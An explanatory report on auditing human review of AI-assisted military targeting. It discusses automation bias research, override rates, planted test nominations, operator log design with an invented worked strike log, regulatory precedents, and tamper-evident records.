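Suppose a system produces 200 nominations, of which 20 are wrong, perhaps because a family lives in a building labeled as a weapons store. A careful reviewer rejects 14 of the wrong nominations and, because she is too cautious, nine sound ones, for 23 rejections in all. A careless reviewer knows that rejecting nothing would look bad, so he also rejects 23, but chooses them at random. Since one nomination in ten is wrong, he would catch about two of the wrong ones.

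| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations rejected | 23 of 200 | 23 of 200 |
| Override rate | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Wrong nominations rejected | 14 of 20 | About 2 of 20 |
| Sound nominations rejected | 9 of 180 | About 21 of 180 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 6 | About 18 |

Both reviewers have the same override rate, so the rate alone doesn't show how well either of them checked the targets. The careful reviewer cut the share of wrong targets among those approved from 10 percent to about 3 percent. The careless reviewer left it at 10 percent, so his review did not make the strikes more accurate.

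Researchers avoid this problem by calculating two rates. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks at cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations the person then accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right ones the person rejects. Applied loosely to the 200 nominations, these definitions give the careful reviewer 30 percent over-reliance and 5 percent under-reliance, and the careless reviewer about 88 and 12 percent.

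An auditor usually cannot calculate these rates from a log, because they depend on knowing which nominations were wrong. After a strike, somebody may eventually find out who was in the building, but there is often no reason to check after a rejection. The nine sound targets that the careful reviewer turned down may therefore look the same as correct rejections.

If tests have shown how often the system errs, a low override rate can show that errors got through. A reviewer who rejected only two of the 200 nominations, for example, could have caught at most two of the 20 wrong ones. But a high override rate can't show that the reviewer stopped the errors. Commanders who demand a minimum number of rejections would only teach careless reviewers to behave like the one in the table.

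The override rate also depends on how much work it takes to reject a suggestion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labeling data. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If approving a nomination takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, reviewers will probably approve some doubtful nominations because of the extra work. Two units with equally careful reviewers could have different override rates because one has a longer rejection form.

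### Does a longer review mean a better one?

Experiments on targeting tasks offer only indirect evidence on whether reviewers who take longer make fewer mistakes, because they did not vary review time alone. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to switch in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with better-hidden features, so either could be the cause.

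Participants in Holbrook's simulation could take as long as they liked, but they still deferred to a robot giving random advice more than half the time. The image with the symbol had disappeared, so they had nothing further to examine. Something similar could happen to a targeting officer who has twenty minutes but can open only a one-line summary.

The timing of an AI's opinion may matter as much as how long the person has to decide. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) had 17 people watch a virtual landscape from a drone and press a button to classify objects as targets or non-targets. A colored marker showed the AI's opinion for two and a half seconds. When the AI was right, people were right about nine times in ten. When a fast AI gave the wrong answer immediately, their accuracy fell to 50.2 percent. When a slower AI gave the wrong answer after a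 delay, their accuracy was 61.1 percent, apparently because they had already begun forming their own view.

The researchers also pooled the participants' answers to simulate teams. When the fast AI gave wrong advice, a team of eight reached only about 74 percent accuracy, because its members tended to make the same mistake. The team reached 100 percent when the wrong advice came from the slow AI. The study was small, and the slow AI was also more accurate, so timing may not explain the whole difference. But the result suggests that eight signatures on a nomination mean much less if all eight people saw the machine's label first.

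A log of ordinary work could make long reviews look less accurate than short ones, because reviewers may spend more time on harder cases. Suppose a reviewer spends one minute on each of 90 clear nominations and gets two wrong, then spends ten minutes on each of ten blurry ones and gets three wrong. Her error rate is about 2 percent for short reviews and 30 percent for long ones, but she would probably have done worse on the blurry cases if she had rushed them. To find out whether time helps, an auditor would have to compare nominations of similar difficulty, or a commander would have to require longer reviews for a randomly chosen group.

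No single review time separates real review from nominal approval, so an auditor has to judge the time spent against the material the reviewer needed to examine. Horowitz and Kahn allowed 10 seconds for comparing the shape of a wing. Reviewers reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a Lavender target, which is twice as long but not enough time to read an intelligence file. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong.

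### Clicks, eyes and brain signals

Besides review time, software can record which images a reviewer opened and how far they zoomed in. These records are some evidence of checking. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions, cites earlier research in which people who checked more, for example by looking up a drug reference, were less likely to follow wrong advice.

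But other participants opened enough information to see that the software was wrong and still made the error, which researchers call "looking but not seeing." As with review times, an auditor can therefore show more easily that an operator didn't check than that they did.

Eye tracking, in which a camera records where somebody looks, would narrow the gap, because it could show that a reviewer opened a satellite image but never looked at the corner with the playground. However, people can look directly at something and fail to notice it because of inattention. A record of the Kabul strike team's gaze might have shown that their eyes passed over the child on the video, but not whether anyone understood what they were looking at.

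Baker and colleagues also recorded brain activity through the scalp. When the fast AI misled people, their button presses were right 50.2 percent of the time, but a program that analyzed their brain signals classified the object correctly 70.1 percent of the time. Their brains seem to have registered what the object was, but they then pressed the button that matched the machine's label. If this holds up in a larger study, even a perfect record of what a person perceived would not show that they used it. Few armies seem likely to record their targeting staff's brain activity for audits.

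### Does having to answer for a decision help?

An operator log might improve reviews just because reviewers know it exists. Psychologists have studied this effect mostly in simulated cockpits, where automation bias is an old problem. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges and a map while steering. Half had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions. The students knew that the gauges were always right but the aid might not be.

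Overall, students who had the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, against 84 for those without it. But the aid gave no prompt for six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, against 0.18 for those without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

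Skitka then tried some remedies with 144 students, of whom 96 worked in pairs. Having a second person monitor the screen made no difference. Neither did telling people they must verify every instruction, or adding the word "Verify" to each one. Training that explained the typical errors did help. Students with that training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events as the others when the aid gave no prompt.

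Requiring people to justify their decisions looked more promising. In an experiment that Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000, people who had to account for their performance made fewer errors of both kinds. Wilkins (2019), in the master's thesis *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only one other published study of accountability and automation. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reported a similar result from a combat-identification experiment with 52 students. Students made more identification errors with an aid that was right 60 percent of the time than with one that was right 80 percent of the time, but the difference disappeared among those held accountable.

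Paying people for correct answers also helps, but it does not solve the problem. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could answer a question or decline to judge, and the AI's advice was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, people with access to the AI answered more questions but were right only about a third as often as people without it. With a reward, they consulted the AI less, overrode it more and did better, but they were still far less willing to decline than people without it. In targeting, declining to judge means sending a nomination back for more intelligence, which is often the right response to a doubtful one.

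The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots in a simulated modern cockpit and made some of them accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of whether they had been made so, double-checked the automation more often, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Pilots already answer for their decisions every day, so a reminder from a researcher may add little, and the same could be true of targeting officers.

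Wilkins tested a situation closer to an operator log, in which nobody stands over the person working. He told half of his 40 participants that he would interview them after a computer game, and the other half that he was not collecting data. The two groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures, including how many resources they shared with the computer player. They did not differ significantly in how ready they felt to justify their decisions, which was the thesis's own measure of accountability. Wilkins also notes that nobody knows how long such effects last. Reviewers may be aware of the log at first but forget about it within months.

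Who reads the log and what they want probably also matter. According to a 1999 research review that Wilkins summarizes, accountability works best when people learn of it before they decide and do not know what their audience thinks. Targeting staff usually know what their commander thinks. If the commander uses the log to identify who is clearing the queue too slowly, reviewers will be accountable for speed and may check less than they would without the log.

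The software could also weaken people's sense that the decision is theirs, as Cummings argues with military examples in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. *Check the box!*, an experiment on hiring software, describes how people who share a task with a machine may unconsciously pass some of the responsibility to it, as they do with colleagues. A log that records who gave each approval might counteract this, but the experiments have not tested whether it does.

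### From volunteers to trained crews

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public who spent a few minutes on an unfamiliar task, and their mistakes harmed no one. There is good reason to expect professionals to do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others, all of which tested experts on the kind of work they normally do. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), professional tutors were less likely than online volunteers to be wrong when the AI was wrong. But when shown only the AI's verdict, the tutors were still wrong on 66 percent of those questions, against 75.5 percent for the volunteers.

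Other differences suggest that real crews could do worse than the participants. Horowitz and Kahn's advisers were wrong at random, and Holbrook's robot disagreed with people half the time, so participants had some reason to be suspicious. A crew that has seldom caught a system in an error over months of use may be the least prepared when it labels a school as a barracks. Crews also work long shifts under pressure to keep up, which a survey with a median length of 12 minutes does not reproduce. Training does not remove automation bias, since *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, finds that badly designed interfaces contribute to it even among pilots.

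The percentages from these experiments should therefore not be applied to a military unit. Officers might not accept 58 percent of a machine's objections, as Holbrook's volunteers did, or follow 8 percent of its wrong advice, as West Point cadets did. The broader lessons probably carry over, such as showing the machine's opinion only after the reviewer has formed one, and making rejection as easy as approval. Only testing a particular crew on its own work can show how well it reviews targets.

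### Planting errors in the queue

Airports already do this with the people who check X-ray images of bags. The software occasionally adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. It records whether the screener flags the threat, and if they do, a message explains that it was not real. Supervisors learn how many threats each person catches during ordinary shifts, which they could not learn from real bombs because there are almost none.

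A targeting unit could do something similar by adding nominations that its own testers know to be wrong. *The extended hollowed mind*, a paper on how AI affects learning and thinking, proposes measuring AI users in general by their override rate on planted errors. This solves the problem in the worked example, because the auditor knows that the planted nominations are wrong. If the careful reviewer catches 70 percent of them, as she does with real errors, and the careless one rejects 11.5 percent of everything, their override rates on the planted errors will soon look very different.

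Telling the careful reviewer from the careless one does not take many tests. Suppose each reviewer gets ten planted errors and has to catch at least five. The careful reviewer would fail by bad luck about one time in 20, while the careless one would pass about one time in 300. With five planted errors and a pass mark of three, the careful reviewer would fail about one time in six, which is too often for a result that could affect someone's career. These odds assume that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If testers plant only obvious mistakes, careless reviewers will catch those too. It would be better to model planted errors on past failures, such as the Minab nomination, by pairing an outdated label with a recent image that contradicts it.

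The main danger is that somebody might bomb a planted target. An airport screener who misses a test image of a bomb endangers nobody, because there is no bomb, but a reviewer who misses a planted error approves a strike on a real place. The software would have to stop that order every time before it reached a weapon, without reviewers seeing any sign of the block. This would be especially risky in a system that sends approved targets straight to an aircraft. Safer fake targets are also less realistic. Testers could choose coordinates in an empty desert so that a failed block would kill nobody, but a careful reviewer who opened a fresh satellite image would recognize the test.

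Other analysts might also copy false information from planted nominations into their own files, where it could outlast the test, much as the old label on the Minab school reportedly survived for years. Someone would have to keep a separate list of every fake and remove each one from every database it had reached.

Knowing that some nominations are fake should make reviewers look harder, which is part of the purpose of the tests. But an officer with doubts about a real target might assume it is a test and approve it, expecting the software to stop the strike. Reviewers therefore need to know that every approval counts as real. Tests also take time, and a unit that planted one fake nomination for every 20 real ones would add 5 percent to its workload. That is tolerable for planned strikes, which staff can review days ahead, but hard to justify when a rocket launcher may drive off within ten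 minutes.

A safer option is to have a second team review a random sample of approved and rejected nominations before anyone acts on them. This puts no false targets into the system. The results of Skitka and of Baker and colleagues suggest that it would work only if the second team saw neither the machine's recommendation nor the first reviewer's decision. Even then, an auditor would learn only how often the two teams disagreed, not how often they were wrong, because the same outdated photograph could mislead both.

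## What an operator log needs to record, with a worked example

An auditor who finds a bad approval has to work out what the reviewer did before giving it. No military appears to have published a format for recording this, and much of the detail therefore has to come from other fields. For example, American hospitals log every click that displays a patient's data, and automated cars record when the driver takes over.

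*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed an early list of what to record for every attack by a remotely controlled weapon: the video and other data presented to the operator, a second video of the operator's hands and console, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The purpose was to prove afterward that a person had ordered the attack. An operator who pressed the button without looking could pass that test, so an investigator checking whether approval was only nominal needs more evidence.

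| Part of the record | What the software should save |
|---|---|
| Time on task | When each person opens, leaves, returns to and closes a nomination; scrolling, zooming and video playback; which other nominations are open |
| Display | The images, map layers, warnings and recommendations on the screen, with their versions; a picture of the screen at the decision |
| Overrides | Rejections, edits, requests for more information, dismissed warnings, aborts, objections and the replies to them |
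| Approvals | The person, their role and authority, the exact version approved, and whether the approval covers one target, a list or a class |

### Time on task

The easiest figure to compute is open time, the time between a reviewer opening a nomination and approving it. To get closer to time on task, an auditor has to subtract idle periods, which requires deciding how long a reviewer can go without touching the computer before they count as idle.

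Hospital researchers use audit logs to estimate how long doctors spend on records, but they disagree about how to count the gaps between clicks. US law requires these logs for security, and according to *Anesthesia Clinical Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation*, each click that displays or changes patient data creates an entry with the action, the time, the patient and the user. Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, treats five seconds without activity as the start of an idle period, according to *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*. *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents* counts gaps of up to five minutes as work.

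The choice of cutoff for idle gaps matters a lot for short reviews. Suppose a reviewer opens a nomination at 14:00:00, clicks at 14:00:03, 14:00:50, 14:00:54 and 14:04:10, and approves it at 14:04:12. The gaps last 3, 47, 4, 196 and 2 seconds. The active time is 9 seconds if the auditor drops every gap longer than five seconds, but 4 minutes and 12 seconds if the auditor accepts gaps of up to five minutes. The shorter cutoff can make a careful reviewer look careless, because a person studying a satellite image may not touch the mouse. The longer one also counts time spent chatting with a colleague.

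Researchers who study online learning have the same problem with longer periods. In *WeBWorK log files as a rich source of data* (2020), which used records from a homework website, moving the cutoff by half an hour changed the average total time by about 25 percent. *Using Learning Analytics to Study Novice Learners' Work* (2026) calls its active time a heuristic estimate and recalculates it with cutoffs of 10, 15, 20 and 30 minutes. Auditors of targeting could do the same with shorter cutoffs and report the review above as "between 9 seconds and 4 minutes". A finding is much safer to rely on if it holds across the whole range.

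*Time-on-Task Estimation with Log-Normal Mixture Model* (2018) fits a statistical model to each person's pattern of clicks instead of applying one cutoff to everyone, so a slow reader is not judged by a fast reader's habits. The model sorts the gaps between clicks into groups, but the data do not prove that one group is work and another is rest. Auditors should publish whatever method they choose. Of the 58 hospital studies in the review that measured active use, only 34 explained how they defined it.

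If the software records scrolling, zooming and video playback as well as clicks, auditors will have fewer long gaps in the log to interpret. They could also watch some reviews during exercises and compare their notes with the log. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* made a similar comparison for 101 clinic visits and found that the logged login and logout times were close to those the observers recorded. That supports trusting the log about when things happened, but it does not show what anyone was paying attention to. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* notes that clinicians and researchers still have to check conclusions from logs against real behavior.

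Reviewers may also have several nominations open at once. *Analysing Parallel and Passive Web Browsing Behavior* (2014) measured idle time both across all of a person's browser windows together and for each window separately. Targeting software needs the second measure, and it should count time only for the nomination in front. If it counted every open nomination, ten nominations open for the same 20 minutes would add up to 200 minutes. When two nominations sit side by side on different monitors, the software can't detect which one the reviewer is reading, so it should label that time as shared.

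An auditor should then add up all of a person's visits to the same target, including any from earlier days.

### What was on the display

Software can record the display by saving a picture or video of the screen, or by saving a pointer that identifies the data on the screen, such as "satellite image 8841, version 2, civilian layer off, zoom level 3".

With a picture, an investigator can see what the reviewer could see, and doesn't need a working copy of the old software. But an auditor cannot easily search thousands of pictures for every approval made with the civilian layer off. Pointers are tiny and easy to search, but the investigator has to rebuild the screen from them, and the rebuilt screen may be wrong.

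Suppose version 4.2 of a recognition model gave a building a score of 0.91 as a weapons store, and the software displayed a warning only for scores below 0.90. The supplier later installs version 4.3, which gives the same building 0.85. An investigator who recreates the reviewer's screen with version 4.3 will see a warning that the reviewer never saw. Even with version 4.2, the recreated screen could still be wrong if somebody has since changed the warning threshold. The record therefore has to identify the image, the model, the display software and the settings, and the military has to keep working copies of all of them.

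*Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control* (2026) applies this approach to a controller for microsurgery. An auditor recomputes each command from the saved input, the frozen model and the configuration, and uses the saved intermediate results only to check the recomputed ones. In targeting, an investigator could rebuild the screen from pointers and compare it with a saved picture, and a mismatch would show that something was missing from the record. A language model can word a summary differently the next time it runs, so the software should save the summary itself.

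A sensible compromise is to save pointers throughout and screenshots whenever a warning appears or someone makes a decision. If the budget allows, the software should also record the screen while the operator has a nomination in front of them. Recording only a few seconds around the decision would often be too little. In Kabul, for example, the child was visible about two minutes before the launch.

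The record should include options that the reviewer did not choose. *Brain API* (2026) tested which of six questions an auditor could answer from a record alone, in software that decides whether to admit requests from AI agents. An auditor could answer two from an ordinary log of admissions and refusals, and all six from the system's own detailed record. The system's developers chose the questions, so the perfect score is not surprising. The more useful result is that the ordinary log lacked several kinds of information, including any trace of the alternatives. If targeting software offered three weapons and the commander approved the largest, an investigator would want to know that two smaller ones were on the list.

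Buyers would have to ask for these features. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, found that the Pentagon's main process for buying software gives weak or no direction on tracing models, although supplementary guidance fills some of the gaps. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) catalogs ways that AI systems fall short of European law, including logs without the operator's identity and logs with no link to the system's version.

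### Overrides

For a rejection, the log should keep the rejected version and a reason. For an edit, it should keep the old and new values, because "coordinates changed" doesn't show where they pointed before. Nominations that nobody decides on also need an entry. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a design for power-grid control rooms that saves rejected and expired approvals as well as completed ones, and logs each approval separately from the action that follows. In targeting, separate entries would show that a commander approved a strike that the crew then aborted.

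A request for more information is most useful if it specifies what is missing. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example from a simulated flood rescue. The software predicts a 92 percent chance of success for a northern route, but it does not act on the prediction because the situation appears unlike any it has encountered. The record lists the missing item, a current observation of the route, and a proposal to send a drone to get it. If a target reviewer wrote "need an image from this week" and someone approved the strike the next day, an investigator could check whether the new image had arrived.

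When a senior officer overrules an objection, the log should keep both the objection and the decision and link them. Otherwise the final entry would show an approval with no sign of the objection. The link proves that the objection reached the senior officer's screen, but not that the officer understood it.

An operator who ignores the software's recommendation is not necessarily careless. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an assistance system that may recommend collecting more information while its user decides at once, for example because a human scout has just radioed in. The log would record only that the user bypassed the recommendation, not the scout's report.

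*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) reserves part of each decision record for human overrides, as evidence of independent judgment. To provide similar evidence when a reviewer agrees with the software, the log should record what the reviewer concluded before seeing the software's output.

### Who approved what

A login identifies the account but not the person using it. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They suggest requiring physical keys to operate the weapon, which the operator and commander must control at all times. Keys make it harder to claim that someone else used the account, although people can still lend them.

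The log also needs to record what the operator was authorized to do. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), which presents a design for AI agents, distinguishes authentication, which identifies an actor, from authority, which defines what the actor may do. An officer might be allowed to approve strikes only when staff expect no civilian deaths. If someone raises the estimate from zero to two after the approval, the officer no longer has the authority to permit the strike. Detecting this requires the log to save the limits on the officer's authority and link the approval to the version with the estimate of zero.

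A commander can approve a whole list of targets with one action, so the log should name every target on the list and show which ones the commander opened individually. When a commander approves a class of targets, such as "any rocket launcher in this valley until 18:00", nobody with the authority to approve has looked at the particular launcher. The entry for each later strike should refer to the class approval and name the person who decided that the target belonged to the class. If the weapon proceeds unless a person stops it, the log needs to name the person on watch and record how long they had to stop it.

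### One strike in twelve lines

The following log is invented. It contains every entry for target T-417, a warehouse. The civilian-presence layer is a map overlay that shows recent signs of people and is off by default.

| Time | Who | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 13:52:10 | Software, model 4.2 | Nominates T-417 as a weapons store, score 0.91; saves version 1 |
| 13:58:31 | Analyst | Opens T-417; turns on the civilian-presence layer |
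| 14:03:05 | Analyst | Adds note: "People at east door, check again"; saves version 2 |
| 14:20:00 | Reviewer | Opens T-417, version 2; T-419 and T-420 already open |
| 14:20:01 | Software | Displays summary page; layer off; analyst's note hidden under "More" |
| 14:20:11 | Reviewer | Switches to T-419 |
| 14:20:19 | Reviewer | Returns to T-417, summary page |
| 14:20:30 | Reviewer | Approves T-417, version 2 |
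| 14:26:44 | Commander | Approves a list of 12 targets in one action, including T-417, version 2 |
| 15:02:18 | Crew | Requests delay; reason: "possible civilians" |
| 15:02:49 | Commander | Refuses delay; no reason entered |
| 15:04:06 | Crew | Releases weapon |

Suppose the strike kills a family in the warehouse. The investigator can conclude that the reviewer's account had the nomination open for 30 seconds and in the foreground for 22 of them, in two visits of 11 seconds each. The account never turned on the civilian layer or opened the analyst's note. The information was available, because the analyst had used the layer about 22 minutes earlier. The commander's account never opened the file on T-417, at least in this system. The crew raised the possibility of civilians 1 minute and 48 seconds before weapon release, and the commander turned down the request after 31 seconds.

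This is far more than the public knows about any of the six real strikes described earlier, but it doesn't establish that the reviewer was negligent. The analyst may have briefed the reviewer in person at 14:15, or the reviewer may have examined the same building the day before under a different target number. The unit may have given the civilian check to someone else. The investigator would have to search the reviewer's other entries, question the analyst and the reviewer, and read the unit's procedures. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), a framework for making algorithmic decisions open to review, includes operating procedures and staff training among the relevant records for this kind of reason. Without those records, the investigator would not know which screens the reviewer was supposed to open.

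It also isn't clear that skipping the layer caused the deaths. To find out, the investigator would need to rebuild the layer as it stood at 14:20. If it showed a dozen people, the reviewer missed an obvious warning. If it was empty, the reviewer skipped a required check but would probably have approved the strike anyway. The analyst's note suggests people were there, but the analyst had asked for another look and so may have been unsure.

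The investigator should also compare the 30 seconds with how long reviews usually took. If this reviewer usually took eight minutes, the investigator should ask what was different that afternoon. If everyone in the unit took 30 seconds, disciplining this reviewer would leave the practice in place. The design of the summary page also needs examining, since it hid a note about people at the door.

The commander's refusal is the most serious entry but the least explained. The commander may have had live video showing that the people had left, or the deadline may have been about to expire. The log records no reason, and all the remaining evidence is outside the software.

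### Voice, chat and a short reason

People in a targeting cell talk, point at screens and answer telephones. Radio recordings, chat messages and audio from the room could fill many of the gaps in the worked log, as the Uruzgan transcript captured the argument over children.

To combine these sources, investigators need the systems' clocks to agree. Suppose the chat server runs 40 seconds ahead of the targeting software, and the analyst typed "door clear now" at 14:20:20, ten seconds before the approval. The chat would record the message at 14:21:00, so the investigator would think it came 30 seconds after the approval. Every system should use the same reference clock, and the log should note any correction to a clock.

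Recording conversations in the room could lead officers to voice their doubts elsewhere, because they know that investigators may listen. Recording radio and chat is less of a change, because the military already does it in many operations.

The easiest addition to the log is a short reason from the reviewer. When the reviewer pressed "approve" at 14:20:30, the software could have asked why the civilian layer was still closed and offered choices such as "seen earlier", "briefed by analyst" or "not relevant", with space for a few words. The answer might be false, but the reviewer would have to give it before knowing how the strike turned out. An investigator could also check "seen earlier" against earlier log entries and ask the analyst whether the briefing took place.

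### A face match and a self-driving car

The EU's AI Act already requires a log of human checks for remote biometric identification, which resembles machine-assisted targeting. These systems compare people, often filmed by a distant camera, with a database and propose matches. People must verify a match before anyone acts on it.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the log to record, at minimum, when each use of the system started and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 14(5), reproduced in a guide from the Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

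The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it places no duty on armed forces. It does show that legislators thought it practical to record the names of people who check a machine's suggestions. But the minimum record it requires is quite limited. In the worked example, it would include the reviewer's name and the time of use, but not the closed layer or the hidden note. The Act also doesn't expressly require each of the two people's verdicts, so a disagreement might go unrecorded.

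The requirement has not yet taken effect. Cooley reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 December 2027 as the new deadline for stand-alone systems. The technical details are also unsettled. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* describes a draft international standard on AI logging that treats manual interventions and audits as events that should trigger an entry. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the standard had reached the final draft stage but was unfinished.

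The second precedent is UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that can keep themselves in their lane without the driver steering. It took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. Every car with such a system must carry a recorder that stores the events listed in the text from UNECE, the UN commission that oversees the vehicle rules. These include the system switching on or off, a request for the driver to take over, and a detected collision.

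The recorder must also store the reason for an event where the regulation lists one. If the driver took control, the entry shows whether they used the off switch, steering wheel, accelerator or brake. If the system asked the driver to take over, the reason might be a system failure or an absent driver. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within one second, and the software version must be identifiable. If two events share a time stamp, the record must still show which came first.

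After a crash, investigators can use these entries to establish whether the driver or the system was in control. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, reports that the main purposes included this and monitoring safety, but not settling liability. A targeting log could copy the short list of events, the reason codes and the clock accuracy. But control is harder to divide in targeting than in a car, where it passes between driver and system at a recorded moment. In the worked log, the software picked the warehouse, the reviewer and commander approved it, and the crew released the weapon, so no single entry marks when a human took control.

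Regulators have since moved towards recording what the vehicle's cameras see. In 2026, governments adopted wider rules for driverless vehicles, which also require a data recorder (UN News, 2026). During drafting, an expert group agreed to make images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs). Those 14 seconds may cover most of what matters in a crash, but in the worked log, the same window around the weapon release would begin about 44 minutes after the reviewer's approval.

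### Keeping the records, and the work they make

The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The car recorder can overwrite its oldest entries when it fills up, and a note to the regulation equates 2,500 time stamps with six months of use. Both periods are far too short for strikes. The public first learned of the Baghuz strike 32 months after it happened, and the Dutch government took about four years to acknowledge its role in Hawija. Even the two-year maximum that Palantir allows for exported copies of its audit log would have been too short in both cases.

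The retention period should start when the strike takes place or the military removes the target from its list, and an allegation of civilian harm should stop any deletion. In 2019, about seven years before the strike, an analyst reportedly noted that the site in Minab looked like a school. A rule that deleted entries once they were five years old would have erased the note while the building was still on the target list.

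Storing text entries costs almost nothing. Twelve lines of 500 bytes come to 6 kilobytes, so a unit that handled 1,000 nominations a day would fill about 2 gigabytes a year. Screen video at 5 megabits per second needs 375 megabytes for a ten-minute review, or about 137 terabytes a year at that rate. That would fit on seven large hard drives, not counting backups. CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, warned in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive data retention could needlessly inflate storage costs.

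Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, argues that armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks and that securing those records would add negligible cost. This argument is convincing for the last minutes at a weapon's controls, but it doesn't cover the analysts and reviewers who worked on the target beforehand, often in other buildings and on other software. For their work, secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than storage, because a screen recording must be classified as highly as the most sensitive item it shows, and few investigators may be cleared to watch it.

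The software can make most entries automatically, but the crew has to type in their reasons. If each reason took 15 seconds, 1,000 nominations a day would use more than four hours of staff time. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) reduces this work by grading actions. Routine, reversible steps need no approval, actions of medium impact need an analyst's countersignature, and only the most serious need a named approval with a recorded justification. However, every strike would fall into the most serious group because it is irreversible, and officers who had to justify a thousand strikes a day would soon paste in the same sentence each time.

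The software should ask for a reason only when the log shows something unusual, such as an unopened layer, a dismissed warning or an overruled objection. In the worked example, the reviewer would have had to give a reason for the approval and the commander for the refusal, and nobody else would have typed anything extra. For an urgent strike, the crew could speak the reason over the radio and link the recording to the log entry afterwards. The software would mark the time of the link so that nobody mistakes it for something written before the strike. Rejecting a nomination should still take no more typing than approving one.

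People also adapt to being recorded. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites research on organizations that keep records for accountability. Most respondents who noticed a change in their organization described it as positive, but some said colleagues had adjusted the timing or content of records, put events into favorable categories, or falsified entries. A reviewer could avoid the question about the civilian layer by opening the layer for one second and closing it, so an auditor should watch for a jump in one-second openings soon after a unit introduces the question.

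## Protecting the record from alteration and letting outsiders check it

A log can mislead an auditor while it is being written, for example when a reviewer opens a layer for only one second. People could also change the log after a strike has gone wrong, and the armed force that holds it has the access and a motive to do so. After the Baghuz strike, an Air Force lawyer accused a unit of falsifying its strike log, and the public still cannot check that accusation. A log should therefore be tamper-evident, so that anyone examining it can detect a later change, and someone outside the armed force should be able to test this.

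In a 2013 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), Gubrud and Altmann sketched a way to protect these records and let outsiders check them, which Altmann restated in 2024. They wanted to make a ban on autonomous weapons enforceable, but thought inspecting weapons beforehand would not work, because the same drone can attack under remote control or by itself, depending on its software. Armed forces would not let foreigners read that software, and could load a different version after the inspectors left.

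Arms inspectors once faced an easier version of this problem. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from outside, although a treaty banned only the SS-20. But they carried different warheads, a physical difference that experts can measure.

### From the console to the treaty body

An operator at a ground station orders a drone to fire at a truck at 10:15:30. The station's computer records what the operator saw and did, from just before the choice of target until shortly after the order. The state keeps this recording.

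A device on the console, which Gubrud and Altmann call a "glass box", stores a hash of the recording and the time of the order. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. The name contrasts with "black box" because anyone may study the device's hardware and software.

The drone carries its own glass box. When the box detects the missile launch, it stores the time, 10:15:32, with a hash of the drone's own data, which the state also keeps. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its code and time stamp over the radio link, and the drone's box stores them too. These records show that this console and this drone were in contact around the time of the attack.

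The console's time stamp for the order must be earlier than the drone's time stamp for the launch. If the drone's box had recorded the launch at 10:15:29, before the order, the drone would seem to have fired by itself. This test works only if the two clocks agree closely. A drone clock three seconds behind would record the 10:15:32 launch as 10:15:29 and make a lawful attack look like a violation.

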